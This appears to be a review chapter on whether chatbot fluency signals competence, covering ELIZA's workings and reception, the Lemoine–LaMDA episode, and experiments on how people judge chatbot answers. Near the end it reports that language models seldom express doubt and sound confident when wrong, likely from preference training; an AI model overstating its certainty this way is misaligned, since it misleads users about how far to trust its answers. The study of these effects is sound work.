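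In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, so the proof is also an enormous piece of software. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Outside mathematics, the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested also became considerably more accurate.

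The history of language models is a serious objection to the claim that fluency and competence diverge in AI. Mahowald and colleagues themselves print continuations of the phrase "The meaning of life is" by five systems. The two oldest produced nonsense, GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced coherent answers. Ability also rose from the oldest system to the newest, and it has kept rising since. Someone who was struck by ChatGPT's prose in 2022 and concluded that such systems would be able to think would have predicted the AI of 2026 better than someone who dismissed the prose as a surface trick.

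Good language and good thinking probably go together in AI systems because text contains knowledge and worked reasoning as well as grammar, so training on more of it can improve both. If so, the inference from an AI system's language to its thinking does not have to rely on how the two are related in people.

The Riemann proof, however, is a poor example of fluent writing. Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tegnér's rule would have led a reader to reject it. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also aimed to prove the hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within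 hours. Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof because it had been checked in Lean, which, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, is a far stricter test than whether an argument looks convincing.

### Comparing systems and comparing answers

The objection is about comparing systems, but a chatbot's user has usually already chosen one and wants to know whether a particular answer is right. Fluency can be useful for comparing systems and still be useless for judging that answer.

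In a hypothetical example, an old system and a new one each answer 100 questions. The old system gives 40 fluent answers and gets 20 of the 100 questions right. The new one gives 90 fluent answers and gets 90 questions right. Within each system, fluent and clumsy answers are equally likely to be right.

| System | Fluent answers that are right | Clumsy answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
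| New | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Both together | 89 of 130 (68%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |

If a reader doesn't know which system wrote one of these answers, its fluency is useful evidence that it is right. A fluent answer is more than twice as likely to be right as a clumsy one, because it probably came from the better system. Once the reader knows which system wrote the answer, fluency provides no further evidence. The strength of the cue is about 1.8 for the two systems together and exactly 1 within each.

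Real systems may not fit the table this neatly. Mahowald and colleagues point out that the first stage of training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true, which is the main reason to expect a rough fit. The wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected are consistent with this account, but they do not show how fluent a system's right and wrong answers are on average. Lin warns against treating the training objective as a full description of a finished product. Later training and added tools can make wrong answers rarer, but they would make the remaining ones easier to spot only if they also changed how those answers read.

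Fluency is also less useful for comparing systems than it used to be. Mahowald and colleagues found that formal competence appeared in models about the size of GPT-2 and then plateaued at a high level. Good grammar can therefore distinguish a modern chatbot from a 1990s program, but not one leading chatbot from another. All six models in *PhantomBench* were modern enough to write good English, yet the worst was about ten times as likely as the best to go along with invented things.

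So the second step in the argument from fluency to policy, that fluency does not track competence in AI systems, is false if it means that fluent systems are generally no more able than clumsy ones. It holds in a narrower form, because fluency is a weak guide to which modern chatbot is more capable, and probably a very weak guide to which of one chatbot's answers are correct. The traveller can reasonably expect more from a 2026 chatbot than from ELIZA, partly because it writes better. But if she knows that her chatbot gets 90% of questions like hers about Schengen insurance right, a beautifully written answer should leave her about 90% confident, as she was before reading it.

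## The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), created between 1964 and 1966. Questioners in Jones and Bergen's Turing test usually identified ELIZA as a machine. The program remains a useful case because a reader can follow its rules by hand and see how little went into each reply.

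### How the program worked

A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a computer, and the program typed a reply on the same machine. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains that the program needed a script, a separate list of keywords and rules for one kind of conversation. The most famous script, DOCTOR, made it reply roughly as a psychotherapist would. The largest set of keywords that Weizenbaum had tried by then contained about 50. For each sentence, the program went through these steps:

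1. Scan the words from left to right for keywords, swapping some words on the way, such as "my" for "your". Cut the text at commas and full stops so that only one phrase remains.
2. Take the keyword with the highest rank and try its decomposition rules in order. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits the phrase into numbered parts.
3. When a pattern fits, use one of its reassembly rules, which build a reply from stock words and the numbered parts.
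4. If there is no keyword, print an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on", or bring back something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum's example is the input sentence "It seems that you hate me". The decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, splits it into (1) "It seems that", (2) "you", (3) "hate" and (4) "me". The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which 3 is replaced by the third part. The program discards the first part and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

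ELIZA does not use the meaning of "hate" here, so "It seems that you refrigerate me" would produce "What makes you think I refrigerate you". The rule (0 YOU 1 ME) requires exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it fits "you hate me" but not "you love and hate me". If the user types "It seems that you hate", that rule doesn't fit, and the program falls back on a looser one such as (0 YOU 0), which fits any phrase containing "you".

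Ranking keywords made ELIZA's replies seem more perceptive. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". The rules for "I" might produce the dull reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he gave that word a higher rank, and the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". A user who found this question insightful would have been partly right, but the insight was Weizenbaum's, and he had it before the conversation began.

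In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program used this stored phrase because "Bullies" contained no keyword, but the question reads like a therapist connecting two parts of a patient's story. In the surviving code, described in Shrager's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021), a counter cycles from 1 to 4, and the program uses its oldest stored phrase if the counter is at 4 when it finds no keyword. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that all the other replies in the conversation respond only to the line just before them, so any further continuity is supplied by the reader.

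### Ignorance that looks like technique

DOCTOR imitates a Rogerian therapist, who follows the psychologist Carl Rogers in reflecting patients' words back to them instead of directing them. Weizenbaum wanted a setting in which a speaker could ask about something obvious without seeming ignorant. He imagined a patient who mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist who answers "Tell me about boats". The patient would assume that the question had a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knew nothing about boats. But if a traveller asked a travel agent whether she needed insurance for Spain, and the agent replied "Tell me about Spain", she would look for another agent.

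A vague reply usually suggests ignorance, because people who know the answer tend to give it. A Rogerian therapist gives vague replies whether or not they know the subject, so their vagueness is much weaker evidence of ignorance. Patients then credit their conversational partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

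The illusion had limits. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a personal problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role. When they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse. He expected people to excuse a few odd replies, but to change their minds about their partner once they had to make too many excuses or their excuses contradicted each other. Weizenbaum's instructions complicate the evidence about early users, because someone who treated ELIZA as a therapist might only have been playing along.

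Psychiatrists and psychologists reacted to ELIZA very differently. In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), Weizenbaum recalled that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, became "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for their field. Jeff Barnett, a programmer who demonstrated a copy in California, remembered two psychology professors laughing and calling it perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy. Both accounts are recollections, but they suggest that knowing about therapy did not reliably keep people from being impressed.

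Weizenbaum became dissatisfied with a program that kept conversations going by hiding its misunderstandings. His 1967 paper describes a new version with a script for arithmetic. The user gives it formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, then asks for the area of a ball with a radius of 10. The program asks whether to assume that a ball is a circle. When the user says no, it asks whether to assume that a ball is a sphere, and then prints 1256.6359. These questions are less like natural conversation than DOCTOR's, but they show the user what information the program lacks.

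### What the term means and who coined it

In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers put together. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, described it in the same decade as a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". She adds that very little interactivity is enough to make people project their own complexity onto a machine.

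Under both definitions, the user is wrong, so applying either one requires knowing what the program can do. That is easy for ELIZA, whose rules fit on a few pages, but much harder for an LLM. Someone who thinks that a leading 2026 model understands a proof may be right in the functional sense, given what such models have proved, whereas the same inference about ELIZA was always wrong. Current systems plainly handle changes of direction and references to earlier parts of a conversation far better than ELIZA did, although Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, suggests that LLMs are essentially as lost as ELIZA at these points.

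Sources disagree about who named the effect. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* attributes the name to Weizenbaum. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, credits Hofstadter, citing page 600 of the 1980 edition of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Berry and Ciston call the name a later coinage. They quote a passage from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that refers to "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" but doesn't name the effect. Most likely, Weizenbaum described the phenomenon and someone else named it.

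### Three claims under one name

People use "the ELIZA effect" for at least three things: mistaking a program for a person, feeling understood by something they know is a program, and overrating what a program can do. Any one of these can happen without the others.

The best-known story of mistaken identity comes from Daniel Bobrow, who worked at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman. According to *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, one of the company's vice-presidents came to the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. A note there explained how to type messages into the teletype, and the vice-president mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow. In other versions, an unnamed victim becomes furious at the replies. Pruijt finds these hard to believe because they depend on so much coincidence. The typescript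 at least names a witness and a company. But even if the story is true, someone who is furious at a stupid conversation has not overrated the other party's intelligence.

Weizenbaum also reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many. Jones and Bergen's low scores for ELIZA are a poor guide to how often this happened, because their questioners could compare the program with a real person. Users in the 1960s had no such comparison, and few could have talked to a computer before, so they might have mistaken ELIZA for a person much more often.

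A user can feel understood by a chatbot without believing anything false about it. A question about their father might help someone think even if they know that the word "father" triggered it, just as a diary can help without understanding anything. Users overrate a chatbot when they misjudge its ability, for example by asking DOCTOR whether to leave a boyfriend and treating its reply as informed advice. Laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are machines can keep users from mistaking them for people, but this disclosure does not help users judge how good a machine's advice is.

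### The secretary and the famous transcript

The most famous evidence for the effect is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

The events are almost the same in the 1976 version, but Weizenbaum uses them to show how quickly people became emotionally involved with the computer and treated it as human. In 1967 he had taken the story as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. Later writers have added to the story. In Pruijt's summary, for example, the secretary confides sensitive personal problems, though neither of Weizenbaum's versions records what she typed.

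Her request for privacy is weak evidence of what she thought of the program. She was typing in front of her employer, and users of DOCTOR were supposed to write about their problems. She might also have asked him to leave if she had been writing a letter. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Machine Down* that people may have liked ELIZA partly because talking to a machine felt private. If so, some users may have confided in it because they knew it was not a person.

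Some writers have assumed that the secretary was also the "young lady" in the published conversation, but Berry and Ciston found no good evidence for this. They also considered whether either woman was fictional or a composite. By August 2024 they were fairly certain of the secretary's name but had not decided how to acknowledge her publicly.

They also found that the published conversation changed between versions. In a copy dated 22 March 1965, the user agrees that she is depressed by typing "He's right". When the program asks whether coming will help, she replies that perhaps she could learn to get along with "father". In the 1966 paper, she types "It's true" instead of "He's right", and first says that she needs some help. The 1965 copy does not mention her mother, who prompts two of the program's replies in the published version. According to Shrager's page, Weizenbaum almost certainly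 constructed the conversation for the paper, or at least heavily cleaned up a real one.

The program's half of the conversation is more trustworthy. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, restored an early version of the original code and ran it on a simulation of the 1960s computer. Using a corrected copy of the published script, they reproduced the conversation almost exactly, with differences in two places where the early code lacked a feature. The same code crashes if the user's sentence contains a number, such as "you are 999 today". The published conversation is therefore good evidence of what ELIZA could do with suitable sentences, but not of how it usually performed.

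Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, ran ELIZA with participants and published two papers about the work in 1967. They valued the program because it kept one side of a conversation constant. Two therapists will respond differently to the same patient, but a script applies the same rules to everyone, so researchers can look more closely at what each patient does. According to Shrager, the team were not explicitly studying how people interpret a computer. They complained that arguments about the machine's supposed intelligence could distract from its value as a research tool.

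A conversation fragment in one of the hospital papers is less impressive than Weizenbaum's example. The participant mentions being depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. When the participant explains that the feelings usually start on the way to work, the program asks for a little more detail. The next line breaks off after "Well, it just happens that". Weizenbaum's example ends by returning to the boyfriend mentioned earlier, but this fragment doesn't connect back to anything said before.

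### A program for studying misunderstanding

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for research into how people interpret machines, and especially how they misinterpret them, and never meant it to be a chatbot in the modern sense. On this view, DOCTOR was an example of what the research tool could do, but it became so famous that people forgot the tool.

"How to make a computer appear intelligent", which Weizenbaum published in 1962, describes a simple program for playing five-in-a-row. Weizenbaum joked that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and that we can measure the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time those observers take to catch on. By that measure, fooling 40% of people for 10 minutes is as successful as fooling 10% for 40 minutes. Including time in the measure is useful because an illusion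 that is strong at first may not last. ELIZA did worse in Jones and Bergen's longer games than in their shorter ones, though different people took part.

Shrager also points to the experiments that Weizenbaum proposed in the 1966 paper. One was to make ELIZA steadily worse and find when people stopped believing in it. Another was to vary what people heard about the program beforehand. A third was to tell people that ELIZA was a machine and then ask what the conversation had led them to believe about it. This would have measured how much people overrated the program separately from whether they mistook it for a person. Weizenbaum outlined a companion paper on understanding and misunderstanding, but never finished it or ran the experiments.

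Copies of ELIZA spread widely. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a version in the programming language Lisp soon after the 1966 paper, and it circulated on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed a BASIC version that owners of early home computers could type in themselves. Most people who used ELIZA therefore used it as a chatbot, outside any experiment.

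Weizenbaum's later account only partly fits Shrager's theory. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum said that his 1962 article was meant to create a powerful illusion of intelligence and then explain the trick, and that he did the same with ELIZA. He joked that this had established him as a "charlatan or con man". That aim did not require a research programme, but the proposed experiments are in the 1966 paper itself, so ELIZA may well have been both a demonstration and a research tool.

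People constantly interpret incomplete evidence, including when they talk to each other, and they are sometimes wrong. Shrager argues that ELIZA relied on this normal process and not on any special weakness in its users. In 1966, Weizenbaum worried that the resulting illusion of understanding could become an illusion of sound judgment, at a time when people were starting to base important decisions on what computers printed.

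### Garfinkel's rival account

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel thought calling ELIZA's users deluded missed what was interesting about them. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday situations. Eisenmann and colleagues used his archive to reconstruct his unpublished work with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968, and with a similar program, LYRIC, in 1969.

Garfinkel had already studied conversations with an even simpler partner in the late 1950s. He invited people to try what he described as an alternative to psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a "counsellor" yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. After each answer, the researchers muted the microphone and the participants commented on what they had heard. The answers were random, but people made sense of them. If an answer puzzled them, they might ask another question to find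 out what the counsellor meant. Garfinkel found that this effort typically made them more satisfied with the conversation.

Suppose a student asks a counsellor whether to leave university and hears "yes", then asks whether to tell her parents and hears "no". She may decide that the counsellor expects her parents to interfere, which is a reasonable interpretation of answers from someone trying to help. Garfinkel held that conversation always depends on such assumptions. People treat each other as competent and as following the same rules until there is a clear sign otherwise. They let small oddities pass and wait for later remarks to explain earlier ones.

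On this account, ELIZA supplied half of each exchange, and the user made the two halves fit together. Garfinkel compared the user to the second violinist in a duet, without whom nobody can tell what the first is doing. Because ELIZA did so little, the user had to do more, and that effort could make the conversation more absorbing. This may be why a program with about 50 keywords could hold someone's attention.

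Garfinkel tried to expose this hidden work by disrupting it. In one run with LYRIC, he typed almost nothing but hesitations such as "Uh" and "Well". The program replied that it understood perfectly, and later asked whether he had always felt that way. The run ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN". People normally give a program something it can respond to sensibly, and when Garfinkel stopped doing so, the conversation stopped making sense. However, his archive contains only fifteen LYRIC runs, and he and his student William Korn were experimenting with the program themselves. The runs illustrate his theory but do not test it on ordinary users.

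He also warned against judging users by their transcripts. Users saw one line at a time and had to answer it, so they couldn't compare the program's replies and notice its tricks as easily as someone reading the printed conversation. Users who seem gullible on paper may have been responding sensibly at the time.

Garfinkel's disagreement with his critics went beyond computers. In a 1964 discussion, the sociologist Erving Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should correct people who believe in them. Garfinkel thought a sociologist's job was to explain the practices that make witches real for the people concerned. Eisenmann and colleagues take the same approach to ELIZA, explaining how its conversations come to have meaning for users without ruling on whether the program is intelligent.

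Garfinkel's theory explains well why people feel understood by a machine, and how they can overrate it without being foolish, but it does not show that they are right about what the machine can do. The student who talked to the random counsellor may have clarified her own thoughts, and there is nothing delusional about that. But if she leaves university because she believes the counsellor weighed her case, she has made a mistake, however normal the process that led her to it.

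Weizenbaum's view was closer to Garfinkel's than the phrase "delusional thinking" suggests. He had written in 1966 that the user supplies the background knowledge and insight. A year later, he argued that even people never understand each other completely, only well enough for a particular purpose. By that standard, ELIZA may be adequate for someone who wants a prompt to keep talking but useless for someone who wants to know what to do.

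### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, meaning it could feel or experience things. To support his claim, he published a transcript of an interview with the chatbot. Google later fired him. Commentators called his belief an example of the ELIZA effect.

The usual explanations don't fit Lemoine well. He knew that LaMDA was a program, so he had not mistaken it for a person. Pruijt lists technical naivety among the proposed causes, but that is an unlikely explanation for an engineer at the company that built the system. He also wasn't necessarily overrating what LaMDA could do when he called it sentient, since sentience is different from capability.

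Weizenbaum expected a program to lose its magic once someone explained it, because observers would see a set of simple procedures and think they could have written it themselves. That holds for ELIZA, with rules like (0 YOU 0 ME), but may not hold for LaMDA. An explanation of how developers train a language model leaves much more room for disagreement, because nobody can read its billions of numbers as a list of rules. Even an engineer who knows how developers built the model can be unsure what the training produced.

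The interview was weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine asked LaMDA what made it a person if ELIZA was not one. It replied that ELIZA only matched keywords to stored phrases, whereas LaMDA used language "with understanding and intelligence". The description of ELIZA is roughly correct, and no ELIZA script could have answered an unexpected question so aptly, so the reply is some evidence of ability. But a model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it had any experiences, so they are weak evidence of sentience. Lemoine had also edited his side of the conversation, much as Weizenbaum seems to have tidied his user's lines.

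His case shows that people with technical knowledge can still see a mind in a chatbot. One engineer's case is not enough to tell how often this happens, or whether people who see a mind in a chatbot also trust it too much.

### Human-like cues, minds and advice

Researchers have studied two ways that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, could affect trust. A human-like voice or manner might make a chatbot's answers seem more accurate. People might also follow a chatbot's advice because they believe it has a mind.

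*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested human-like cues in an online experiment with 2,165 people in the United States. Participants used a simulated LLM that answered in text alone or in text with speech, and that referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made people see the system as more human-like and rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only in one of the contexts tested.

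A voice does not make an answer more accurate, so the result is a fairly direct example of a misleading cue. People may have trusted the answers because they saw the system as human-like, but speech could also have raised accuracy ratings by holding attention or making the answers easier to follow. The weak effect of "I" suggests that small human touches in the wording matter less than a voice.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people how far an LLM was capable of consciousness and other mental states. The participants then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing an LLM's advice. If seeing a mind in a chatbot generally makes people defer to it, participants who thought the LLM more conscious should have followed its advice more.

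The analysis found strong evidence against a positive link between attributing consciousness to the LLM and taking its advice. People who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, tended to take its advice less, while those who credited it with more intelligence, such as the ability to reason or plan, tended to take it more.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the ELIZA story, in which people trust a machine's judgment because they see a mind in it. Participants seem to have distinguished between a system that feels and one that reasons, and to have relied on the one that reasons. Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient might therefore be a poor guide to whether he would have taken its advice on travel insurance.

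The two studies are compatible. A voice could make a system seem both more human-like and more competent, with only the impression of competence affecting trust. But Colombatto and colleagues measured people's existing beliefs without changing them, so their study cannot show that seeing intelligence in an LLM causes people to follow its advice. People who already trusted LLMs might have rated them as more intelligent because of that trust. The study also asked people to make decisions in an experiment, whereas ELIZA's users were supposed to bring personal problems. Someone who wants comfort may care much more about whether a chatbot seems to feel something.

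## Judging whether a single answer is correct

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer about travel insurance has to decide how much to trust it, often without knowing enough to check it. She may trust the chatbot's answers too much or too little overall, which is a failure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. She may also be no more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones, which is a failure of discrimination. Researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately because a person can be good at one and bad at the other.

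### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose the traveller reads ten answers and writes down how likely each is to be right. She gives five of them a 90% chance, and three are right. She gives the other five a 60% chance, and two are right.

To find her expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

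ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |c − a|

Here N is the total number of answers. For each group, n is the number of answers, c is the average confidence and a is the share that are right. The traveller's ECE is (5 ÷ 10) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (5 ÷ 10) × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.25. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, a high ECE can mean overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

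The area under the curve (AUC) takes its name from a graph, but it has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the right one received more confidence, counting a tie as half:

AUC = (W + T ÷ 2) ÷ (R × F)

R and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers, W is the number of pairs in which the right answer received more confidence, and T is the number of ties. The traveller's five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer received more confidence in 9 of them, and 12 are ties, which count as half each, so her AUC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and always having more confidence in the right answer gives 1.

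If she takes 25 points off every rating, her ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05, but her AUC is still 0.60. General advice to trust chatbots less could therefore improve people's calibration without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

### What readers learn from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to 301 adults in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants had multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others had trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o. Of the participants, 122 read the models' default explanations, and 179 read versions in which the researchers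 varied the length and the certainty of the wording.

The team compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, a number users normally don't see. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, the team gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

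| Model | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, readers of default explanations | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, readers of default explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers would rate the right one higher about 59 or 60 times in 100. The models' internal confidence would be higher for the right one 75 to 78 times. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

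Readers of the multiple-choice explanations were also clearly overconfident. For trivia, the readers' calibration error was close to that of GPT-4o mini's internal confidence, but the model's confidence was generally too low, while much of the readers' error was overconfidence.

The size of the readers' overconfidence is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the team picked questions to span the range of each model's confidence, which brought in many doubtful answers. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who gave every answer an 80% chance of being correct would be 17 points overconfident on the chosen questions but 5 points underconfident on the full set. The selection lowered accuracy less for GPT-3.5 (from 63% to 55%) and hardly at all for PaLM2 (from 51% to 50%).

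The discrimination result is more robust. On the full sets of questions, the AUC of internal confidence was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini, so the models' advantage over their readers did not come from the choice of questions. But most participants were not experts in the subjects and had little besides the explanation to judge by.

### Readers who know the subject

People may do much better on familiar subjects. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, such as heartburn or a child's fever. Depending on the reply, 62 to 87% of people agreed that the advice was accurate when it was (ten replies), and 11 to 36% agreed when it was not (five replies). A confident or tentative tone made little difference, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way.

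This is much better than the near-chance performance that Steyvers and colleagues found, but the survey is weaker evidence. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without a clinician's review, and the inaccurate ones may have been unusually easy to spot. They also did not vary tone and accuracy independently.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a topic were no better at judging the answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to end up with the right answer, as were people who trusted the chatbot more.

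Some training in a subject may not be enough either. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students assessed answers by GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions that no model got right, the students labelled a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments. However, they had to say which model was correct, which may have encouraged them to pick one.

### Length, reasons and sources

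Chatbots often write like experts, with structured replies, citations and assertive phrasing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that this style can lead users to mistake polish for reliability. Experiments have varied several parts of the style separately.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of AI models' explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about 9 words. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with only a statement of certainty. But their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with only a statement of certainty (0.57).

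In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, along with replies from an invented LLM called Theta that was right half the time. To test the effects of explanations and sources, they varied whether the replies included an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
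|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the team had kept only questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot. The wrong answers to these questions often seemed more plausible. Comparing the table's rows shows that adding an explanation raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, whereas adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

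Most of the benefit from sources probably depends on reading them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though the people who clicked may already have been more careful. The sources were also real and relevant, and a chatbot's sources sometimes aren't.

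Readers do pay some attention to what an explanation says, but most still accepted wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones.

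### Tests on newer models

Steyvers and colleagues studied old models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but readers might still struggle to spot the ones that remain. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. High-school graduates judged whether its answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

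| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's steps | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| The model's full steps | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not fully support this. The model's full steps raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so people judged as well with the full steps as with arguments on both sides. Each acceptance rate also rests on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The experiment does suggest that people have difficulty judging newer models'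 answers too, since even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A conversation might reveal more than a written explanation because the user can ask questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Without feedback, an assistant that had always defended wrong answers persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always defended right answers, 38%. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%, respectively.

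This was a test of deliberate persuasion, and a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake might defend it less skilfully. But the result suggests that people can't tell whether a system is reliable just by talking to it. Participants needed to find out how its earlier advice had turned out.

### Why chatbots sound sure

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report that LLMs seldom express doubt unless asked to. People rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so a chatbot can be convincing without writing "definitely". When the team instructed models to include phrases of certainty or doubt, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, averaged over five languages, compared with 39% and 49% for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

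One likely cause is the training stage that uses people's preferences between responses. People can see at once that a response is detailed and confident, but checking whether it is true takes effort.

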